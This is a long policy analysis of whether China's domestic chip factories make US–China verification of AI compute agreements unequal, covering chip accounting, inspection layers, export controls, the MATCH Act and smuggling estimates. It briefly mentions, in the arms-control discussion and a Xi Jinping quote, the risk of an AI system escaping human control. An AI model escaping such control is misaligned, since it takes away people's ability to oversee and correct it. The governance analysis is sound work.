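# Do Domestic Chip Factories Make US–China Verification of AI Computing Power Unequal?

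## What a US–China compute agreement would have to check

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialized processors working together for months, so compute is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can hope to see and count. Algorithms and data are harder to track because they fit on a few disks. Many proposals for an international limit on AI therefore focus on compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

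Neither government is likely to accept such a cap on the other's word, so the two would need a compute verification regime, meaning the declarations, inspections, devices and intelligence by which each party checks the other's AI computing. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. US export controls bar China from buying the best of those chips, and it is building up its own factories. A country that makes its own chips keeps the records of them itself, instead of leaving records with foreign suppliers as a buyer does. Researchers and officials disagree about whether that difference rules out an agreement on equal terms.

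### From wafer to data center

AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300 and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei, are processors built to train or run large AI models. Factories called fabs make them on silicon wafers, which are thin discs about 30 centimeters across. Over several months, machines project patterns of light onto each wafer, etch away material and deposit new layers, until it holds several dozen copies of a large processor. Only a few companies, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese, build the most advanced of these machines. Export restrictions on the machines are called equipment controls and are separate from restrictions on finished chips.

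The fab then tests the processors, and some fail. The share that works, called the yield, varies widely between factories, and companies guard the figure closely. A packaging plant cuts the wafer apart and mounts the working processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Most advanced AI chips need HBM, and it usually comes from a different company. Server makers put the packaged chips on circuit boards and the boards in racks. In the data center, fast network links connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

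Inspectors could count at each stage, but converting one count into another takes more information. Someone who knows how many wafers entered a fab still needs the yield to know how many processors came out, and the supply of HBM to know how many of those became usable AI chips. Even a perfect count of chips isn't enough to measure compute, because one model of chip may have several times the computing power of another. Analysts therefore convert to a common unit such as the B300-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia B300s with the same total computing power.

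### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what verifiers would need to establish. It describes a "Prover", the state trying to show that it complies, and a "Verifier", which may be the other state or an international body. The Prover's companies declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The Verifier checks that the declared uses follow the rules and that nothing large is missing from the declarations. If both are true, every large use of AI compute in the country complies, whether the rule is a cap on training, a duty to test models before release, or something else.

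Each job covers two cases. A declaration can be false, or it can be true but describe an activity that breaks the rules. Undeclared compute can be secret work on chips the Verifier knows about, or it can be chips the Prover never reported, which might be in a known data center or in a separate building. Baker and colleagues limit all of this to "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking anything smaller would bring inspectors into ordinary computer rooms and require more precise methods than anyone has.

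A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would catch a false declaration nine times in ten and a hidden data center one time in five. A government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data center, so the regime's detection rate would be one in five. Better audits of declared training runs would not change that. Baker and colleagues call the weakest-check rule an approximation, because a cheat might avoid the weakest point if a violation there were too expensive, and several small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one. They suggest guarding against small violations with a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the size that matters overall.

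Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Intelligence overlaps with what arms controllers call national technical means, which are the satellites, intercepts and other sources of its own that a state can use without the other side's help. The layers that rely on people could be put in place soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

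Domestic factories matter mostly for one of these checks, the search for unreported chips. A network tap or power meter monitors only the machines it is attached to. If a chip leaves a factory uncounted and goes to an unknown building, it will have no tap on it, and it will have a trustworthy security feature only if the factory built one in. So a country could allow the most thorough inspection of every declared data center and still leave its rival unsure whether it has undeclared chips elsewhere.

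### Tracking chips or searching for data centers

Inspectors could look for large data centers, which use a lot of power, give off heat, and show up in satellite photos. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking the chips, for four reasons. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a large data center. Covert data centers may be hard to detect. Chips are more closely tied to the activity being regulated. Finally, few companies make AI chips, so inspectors could monitor a narrow supply chain.

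Distributed training may be the biggest problem for verification that relies on finding buildings. Scher and Thiergart observe that without an agreement, developers would concentrate training in a few big data centers, but that under a ban, a violator would have a strong incentive to spread it out. Several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a prohibited run. Verifiers might then have to monitor fairly small data centers too, which are much easier to mistake for something else.

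Chip accounting has two steps. Verifiers first locate every AI chip, either by inspecting what a state declares or by monitoring the fabs, and then make sure that each chip stays where they can check on it. Scher and Thiergart describe two methods for the second step. The low-tech method is for inspectors to visit data centers, count the chips and leave cameras behind, which could begin at once if they had access. The high-tech method is for each chip to prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

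Both methods require verifiers to know about the chip already. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that both depend on securing the supply chain, and that verification needs some participation from the countries being inspected. They also recommend monitoring data centers, though they consider this less reliable than monitoring chips. Their case for monitoring chips is strongest when the supply chain's bottleneck lies outside the inspected country. A domestic fab may be just as easy to monitor in principle, but the country's government controls inspectors' access to it.

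### Certifying absence with and without domestic fabs

To certify absence is to conclude, with stated confidence, that a country has no undeclared compute above an agreed size. Complete certainty is not on offer. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level that a verifier might find sufficient. The calculation behind such a conclusion is a kind of bookkeeping:

undeclared chips = baseline + imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips − chips found at declared sites

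The baseline is the stock of chips that already exists when the agreement begins. Every other term is a running total from that date.

An import-dependent state makes almost no AI chips itself, so a verifier can estimate its supply from foreign makers' sales records. Suppose those records show a million chips shipped, inspectors find 970,000 at declared sites, and the country can prove that it scrapped 20,000. The verifier then knows that 10,000 chips are unaccounted for, and may have their serial numbers. This method can miss some computing power, because smugglers route chips through third countries, the baseline may be uncertain, and a company can rent computing power in a data center abroad without importing anything. But the main figure comes from outside the country under inspection, which cannot easily change it.

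A fab-owning state has factories on its territory that can make AI chips in quantity. The figure for domestic production comes from those factories, so either the state lets inspectors in to check it or the verifier estimates it from outside. Suppose outside estimates range from 800,000 to 1.2 million chips, the state declares 900,000, and inspectors find all of them. The state could still be hiding up to 300,000 chips. If the agreement treats 50,000 hidden chips as dangerous, the verifier cannot certify that no dangerous stock exists, even though inspectors found no discrepancy. An estimate that is too low by the same amount each year misses three times as many chips after three years as after one.

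Real countries fall between the two types. China can still buy some American chips under license. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip available to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that orders had been few because China was trying to build its own range of chips, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so, and a lag in quality does not show how many chips China could make unobserved. Still, if he is right about the orders, a growing share of China's compute will come from domestic production, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check. The United States has its own fabs but also imports many chips.

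### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

People who call verification between the two countries asymmetric may mean any of three things, and the policy that follows depends on which.

Unequal verification may mean unequal duties. An agreement could require inspectors at Chinese fabs with no comparable requirement for fabs in Arizona. Duties can also be unequal when the same rule applies to both countries, since opening every AI chip factory to inspection puts a greater burden on the country with more factories.

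Verification may also be unequal in the sense that, if each government hid 50,000 chips, one would be more likely to be caught than the other. This is the underlying concern about domestic fabs. Inspecting the country with more unseen production more heavily would make the chances of being caught more equal but the two countries' duties less equal, so a negotiator who insists on equality in both may get neither.

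"Unequal" may also refer to the consequences of successful cheating. A hidden stock of a given size gives little advantage over a rival with millions of chips in lawful use, but a large advantage over one the agreement has cut to a few hundred thousand. Tighter limits therefore require better detection. Baker and colleagues point out that violations become easier as chips and algorithms improve, so a hidden stock too small to worry about in one year may be large enough to matter a few years later. They add that a state that holds back alone may weaken its own industry and still face some dangers from its rival's systems, such as an AI system that escapes human control.

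Complaints about the terms of the deal are separate from these three, although people mix them up in practice. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. That objection would apply even if verification were perfect, but it still matters for verification because a government that thinks the terms are unfair has more to gain from breaking them.

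### Where the talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but the talks have not so far come close to counting chips. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing announced this as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats that difference as significant and lists verification and access among the concerns that could complicate the talks.

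US–China talks on AI sped up in September. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and the proposal did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, at the end of which the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave nearly the same account, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence",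 the Trump administration's preferred term.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, who warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Letting foreign inspectors count American chips would go far beyond what his warning seems to allow.

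Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military action by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding on AI safety but gave no terms. AsiaOne reported that days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

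None of these announcements limits compute, requires either country to declare its chips, or gives anyone a right to inspect a data center or a fab. By early December 2026, no agreement on compute had been made public, and it was unclear whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), released on November 24 by researchers from both countries, sets out several ways to check claims about AI. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

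## The case that owning factories rules out an equal agreement

The pessimistic case about domestic factories usually turns up in pieces, in articles about export controls, treaty cheating or Chinese industrial policy. Put together, it has four premises:

1. To certify that a country has no undeclared compute, a verifier has to know how many AI chips the country has.
2. For imported chips, that number comes from foreign sellers. For chips made at home, it comes from the state under inspection.
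3. China makes its own AI chips and is a closed society, while the United States is open and its companies obey the law.
4. A state will not accept limits on itself that it cannot check on its rival.

If all four are true, China could verify American compliance but the United States could not verify China's. The United States would then refuse any agreement that put the same limits and duties on both countries.

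The first premise is a little too strong. A verifier can manage with a good enough estimate, and it might find a secret data center without counting chips, though distributed training makes that less likely.

The second premise is mostly about access to factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a state can use alone, those that require the other state to admit inspectors, and those that require agreements about hardware. Inspecting a chip factory to determine its output requires the other state's permission, and the paper warns that governments may see on-site inspections as a threat to their sovereignty.

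The third premise combines two claims, and the argument needs both. The first is that Chinese companies make AI chips in quantity. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, puts their share of AI accelerator shipments within China at more than 41 percent in 2025. The second is that outsiders can learn less about chipmaking in China than in the United States. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that the Chinese state has censored even articles asking whether the country is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. Chinese analysts, by contrast, can read about American fabs in company accounts, planning applications, lawsuits and newspapers. The United States also has fabs, so if owning them creates an obstacle only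 on the Chinese side, it does so because China combines them with secrecy.

The fourth premise is political, and arms control offers some support for it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the gap between Washington and Moscow over a nuclear test ban could be summed up in a single number. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, attributes the most thorough treaty verification to political symmetry between the parties.

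Supporters of the three rival views each reject a different part of the argument. Those who want to keep China dependent on foreign chips and tools accept the reasoning, but they think policy can still hold down Chinese production, which would make the third premise false. Supporters of factory inspection reject the second premise, because inspectors and cameras inside a fab could produce a count that the government does not control. Those who argue for mutual unverifiability hold that neither government can certify that the other has no undeclared compute, so they reject the contrast between an open America and a closed China. They must also weaken the fourth premise, since two governments that cannot check each other would have to accept limits anyway.

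### The American argument for denial

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the strongest American version of this case. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that treaties work by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over the compute, fabs, talent and energy that go into it. They measure that competition in GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour), model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and conclude that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." They therefore want Washington to deny China the inputs, including chips, cloud access, software and expertise,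 without seeking its cooperation. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing these claims, using ideas from one author's conversation with it.

The inputs on that list pose very different problems for an inspector. Weights are as hard to track as any other data, and nobody can cap engineering talent. But inspectors can count chips, and the number of chips limits GPU-hours. Fifty thousand chips running day and night for 90 days supply at most 108 million GPU-hours, so a verifier who can limit the chips can also limit the computing. The remaining difficulty is who supplies the count when the factory is in China. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss what an inspector inside a fab could measure, so they assert their conclusion about factories more than they argue for it.

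Most of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on enforcement is about imports. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take such leaks as a sign that nobody could enforce a treaty on AI. But the four-premise argument treats imports as easier to count than domestic production. If smugglers can make sellers' records unreliable, the difference between a country that buys its chips and one that makes them is smaller than the argument supposes.

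The leaks also count against denial, which depends on the same policing. Dodge and Hochberg accept that today's enforcement falls well short, and they cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. They could still reply that leaks would do more harm under a treaty, because the United States would be holding back while the leaked chips went into a hidden stock, whereas under an embargo it keeps building. That is a serious argument for denial, but it would apply even if China had no fabs.

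Their claims about Chinese intentions are also separate from the question of factories. They say Beijing wants arms control on AI partly because China is behind in models and hardware and gains if everyone else slows down. They also say Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies ignored it. If they are right about the cheating, the United States needs better verification, but their claim does not show that inspectors would be unable to count chips. In one of their own examples, the Versailles Treaty, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty and did nothing effective, so a better count of German weapons would not have solved the problem.

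The evidence about what Beijing wants is indirect on both sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements in which Chinese leaders ask for cooperation. In 2026, for example, Xi Jinping warned that AI could escape human control and called for "a consensus-based global governance framework". But the institute campaigns for an international agreement, and speeches commit China to little. Dodge and Hochberg infer Beijing's plans from its record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet conduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes a milder position. It calls the 2024 understanding that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons a sensible step, but says China is far less likely to accept an agreement that constrains its development of AI.

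The third broad claim is that software leaves nothing to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. This is an obstacle to an agreement about what people may use AI for. It matters much less for a cap on chips or on the size of training runs, and it cannot create inequality between the two countries, because American and Chinese models leave equally little trace.

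*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is the most direct reply to the claim that verification is impossible. Under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. Checking rules on AI development and use in data centers looks possible within a few years, given serious effort, and one scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centers. Such hardware could check what the chips are doing, which an inventory could not, but it would not cover chips that never reach a known data center. The report is therefore a good answer to the concern about software and a weaker one to the concern about factories.

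Some American researchers would prepare for verification before deciding whether to rely on it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It describes this as creating "option value" for later cooperation. This would be a much smaller step than signing a treaty, and it would produce evidence about which checks China accepts, which neither side of the argument has now.

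### Beijing's complaint about the seller

Chinese officials and scholars make the American complaint in reverse. Export records show which chips foreign customers bought, but not how many American companies installed in American data centers, because domestic sales are not exports. A regime built on those records would monitor foreign buyers but not American companies.

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University make the fullest scholarly case in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. They examine a leaked draft of an American rule that would have sorted chip purchases worldwide by size. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would probably have qualified for a conditional exemption. Larger buyers would have needed Washington's approval and, on Yao and Li's reading, would have had to disclose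 the data center's purpose, who rented its computing power, and the design of the models. For purchases above 200,000 processors, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in the American AI industry. US officials might also have claimed the right to enter foreign data centers, inspect the servers and read their operating logs. Yao and Li call this "one-way transparency" and say it would make Washington the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure.

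The government withdrew the draft in March 2026 without issuing it, and several of the powers Yao and Li describe are their projections from existing export law. Their examples also mainly involve buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The principle still applies to China because none of the draft's disclosures would have given a foreign government any information about compute inside the United States.

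The United States has continued to extend its controls to third countries. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

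An earlier statement from the commerce ministry bears more directly on verification. In May 2025, the ministry objected to American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. It argued that the guidance discriminated against Chinese companies and deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips, Hong Kong's public broadcaster reported (RTHK, 2025). The Star's *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings* (2025) reports that the ministry also warned that anyone who "enforces or assists in enforcing such measures" could be breaking Chinese law. A Chinese company that helped American officials trace its chips might run the same risk. Beijing could not block access to sellers' records, but inspectors would need its consent to follow the chips after delivery, so even China's imported chips are not fully open to outside checking.

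Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, provided that the US government gets a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. In May 2026, Trump said that China had not approved purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance accepts that China's strategy is part of the reason, but says the testing also raises fears of tampering and hidden back doors, and that accepting the terms could amount to "recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules". If Beijing objects to American testing of chips it wants to buy, it would presumably object more strongly to American inspectors in its own factories.

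Chinese commentators ask instead for equal treatment. In late August 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that Washington must show that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It added that all parties must jointly draw the line between security threats and ordinary competition. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account often signals official thinking. In aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Fudan professor Cai Cuihong favors exchanges on incident reports and methods for testing models. She says China would not accept being drawn into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

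This kind of reciprocity would not necessarily give inspectors access to fabs. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai says advanced chips are unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon, and that cooperation suits subjects where neither side has to open its most sensitive technologies. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about military systems in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expects mutual transparency on nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be hard to achieve soon, while Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests "limited two-way transparency" in which the two sides share some testing practices. These are scholars' opinions, and the official statements above neither accept nor reject inspectors in Chinese fabs. But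 a reciprocal regime that excluded sensitive sites would not give the United States the production count it now lacks.

Trade grievances make the problem harder. Participants at this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai named export controls and the US blacklist of companies as their main complaint, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. As a goodwill gesture, they most often asked the US to remove companies from the list. A verification system run through the same export controls would start with little support in China.

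The most direct answer to the complaint is to count production instead of exports. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor chips from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. A chip bound for Texas would go through the same checks as one bound for Shanghai. Most American companies' chips come from Taiwan, so inspectors would need access there too. Where monitoring was not feasible, production would stop. The seller would lose its exemption, and the Chinese state would no longer be the only source for the count of Chinese output. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex, partly because a chip's capabilities are hard to judge from the outside.

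Even a fair count would leave the Commerce Department deciding who may buy chips, so the complaint about a gatekeeper needs a separate answer. Scher and Thiergart describe a shared list of controlled countries, which would in effect require an international authority to license exports of AI chips and their main components. They doubt the arrangement would hold if a member later decided to break it.

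## The case for keeping China dependent on foreign chips and tools

Even if the pessimistic case about factories is right, the problem might be avoidable if China never has enough of them. If nearly all of China's AI chips came from abroad, verifiers could estimate its supply from sellers' records, as they would for any import-dependent state. Two camps in Washington want China to stay dependent. One would deny it the machines that make chips, while the other would sell it enough American chips to reduce its incentive to make its own. Both care more about keeping an American lead than about verification, so neither has worked out in much detail what its policy would mean for an agreement.

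### What the machines do

The hardest machines to replace are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that the Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in the world. ASML also ships about 90 percent of deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the next most advanced kind.

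An EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and mirrors direct that light onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The Dutch government has banned exports of these machines to China since 2019. An immersion machine uses 193-nanometer light and sharpens the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. A single immersion exposure is too coarse for the finest parts of a modern AI chip, but a chipmaker can build up smaller features by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling chips of the 7-nanometer generation by 2022 without any EUV machines.

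Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful. A 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion machine has to repeat about a dozen of the most critical ones. Each repetition takes more machine time and adds another chance of a defect. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's newer 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, and that its yield may be as low as 20 percent.

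### Denial and the chip registry

IFP connects equipment controls to verification more directly than most. It wants Washington to tighten the controls until American companies produce virtually all AI chips. The Commerce Department would then have those companies track their customers, and would compile the information in a registry of AI chips that could support verification and intelligence work. Separately, intelligence agencies would learn to find foreign computing power without the other side's help, using intercepts, informants, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply-chain accounting. IFP compares this to how they track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

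The registry would miss every chip SMIC made, so it would be nearly complete only if the equipment controls had already worked. IFP estimates that existing controls give the United States 50 to 100 times China's production of AI computing power, but only about 10 times as much compute to use. China makes up much of the difference with foreign chips. It buys some under license and smuggles others, and front companies may be ordering more from TSMC and Samsung. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. Taken at face value, IFP's ratios imply that China's own factories supply between a tenth and a fifth of the compute it can use.

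Even a small share could be too large for a verifier, who cares about how many chips could go unnoticed. If outsiders could estimate only that China made between 150,000 and 250,000 chips a year, China could leave up to 100,000 of them undeclared, and the registry would not help find them. Denial therefore has to keep Chinese output so low that even a large error in the estimate would be harmless, which is much harder than keeping the United States ahead.

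### What the MATCH Act would restrict

American equipment controls rely heavily on lists of named companies, so Chinese companies that are not on a list can still buy immersion machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would extend the restriction to all of China. As introduced in April 2026, the bill barred exports of deep ultraviolet machines to China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It gave allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that depend on American technology, including ASML's, whose light sources come from Cymer in California.

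The bill also dealt with machines already in China. The March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), directed officials to press allies to refuse licenses both for supplying equipment to certain Chinese plants and for servicing it there. Congress has since softened the bill, but a later version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. ASML could keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission, under the terms described in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

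By July, sponsors expected the MATCH Act and two bills on chip exports to be attached to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on December 3, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Then Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who generally supports export controls, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against the act.

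Dutch opposition matters because ASML, which makes the machines, is a Dutch company. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and the European Union's trade commissioner has also objected. Beijing has an interest in publicizing the dispute, but IO+, a Dutch outlet, describes the same objections. Denying China the machines doesn't require its consent, but in practice it requires cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, or enough American pressure to replace that cooperation.

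### What the controls have done so far

Equipment controls have almost certainly held back Chinese output. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025, but most used silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before sanctions took effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled Nvidia servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the list price. Buyers would have little reason to pay that much if Chinese factories could supply enough comparable chips.

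The controls have also encouraged stockpiling. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement on lithography in January 2023, but the Dutch did not complete their part until September 2024, and Chinese companies bought machines in the meantime. In 2024 they took about 70 percent of ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines, or close to 90 machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that these alone could support several million 7-nanometer wafers a year, which looks a little high. By their own figures, each machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year and each wafer needs more than 90, so 90 machines running nonstop could process about 2.3 million wafers, or somewhat more if older machines handled the simpler layers. A tenth of that would still be enough for Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of processor silicon it packages into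 AI chips.

If that is right, a ban on new machines would do little to reduce Chinese output soon, because China already has more lithography capacity than it can use. Memory, packaging and poor yields are more likely to limit output. Restricting servicing would be more effective. The machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, and Fedasiuk and Torres warn that the existing fleet could keep running indefinitely if this servicing continues. Congress has weakened the MATCH Act's servicing restrictions.

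A servicing ban would deprive verifiers of a source of information, though. An ASML engineer who visits a Chinese fab twice a year can see that a machine is still there and may be able to tell how heavily it has been used. Few other outsiders get that close to the machines. A licensing system could preserve the visits, and Washington could make reports from them a condition of the license, if the Dutch government agreed and China still let the engineers in.

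ASML argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The company expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so it has a financial interest in opposing a blockade. Better evidence comes from SMIC, which has tested a Chinese-made immersion machine, designed for 28-nanometer chips, on 7-nanometer work. Fedasiuk and Torres cite the tests as a reason to control machines by what they can do. But export controls don't cover a machine that China makes for itself, and could slow it down only by restricting its foreign parts. China would also still have a long way to go from a trial to a fleet of reliable machines.

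Nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls. China already wanted its own industry, having set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions. The controls have most likely cut output in the short run and strengthened the drive to replace foreign tools in the long run. That long-run effect could be worse for verification than the production figures suggest. While China depends on ASML, outsiders can use the company's sales records to estimate the maximum number of advanced wafers Chinese fabs can process. They will no longer be able to do this once China makes its own machines.

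### How many chips the sales records miss

Keeping China dependent on foreign chips helps a verifier only if someone can track the chips after they are sold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (a unit like the B300-equivalent, but based on an older Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

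Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, each using a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, with two cases accounting for nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

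The other method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in 2024 (an estimated 38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells a year (perhaps 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling and gets a median of 700,000. The final estimate averages the results of the two methods, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases.

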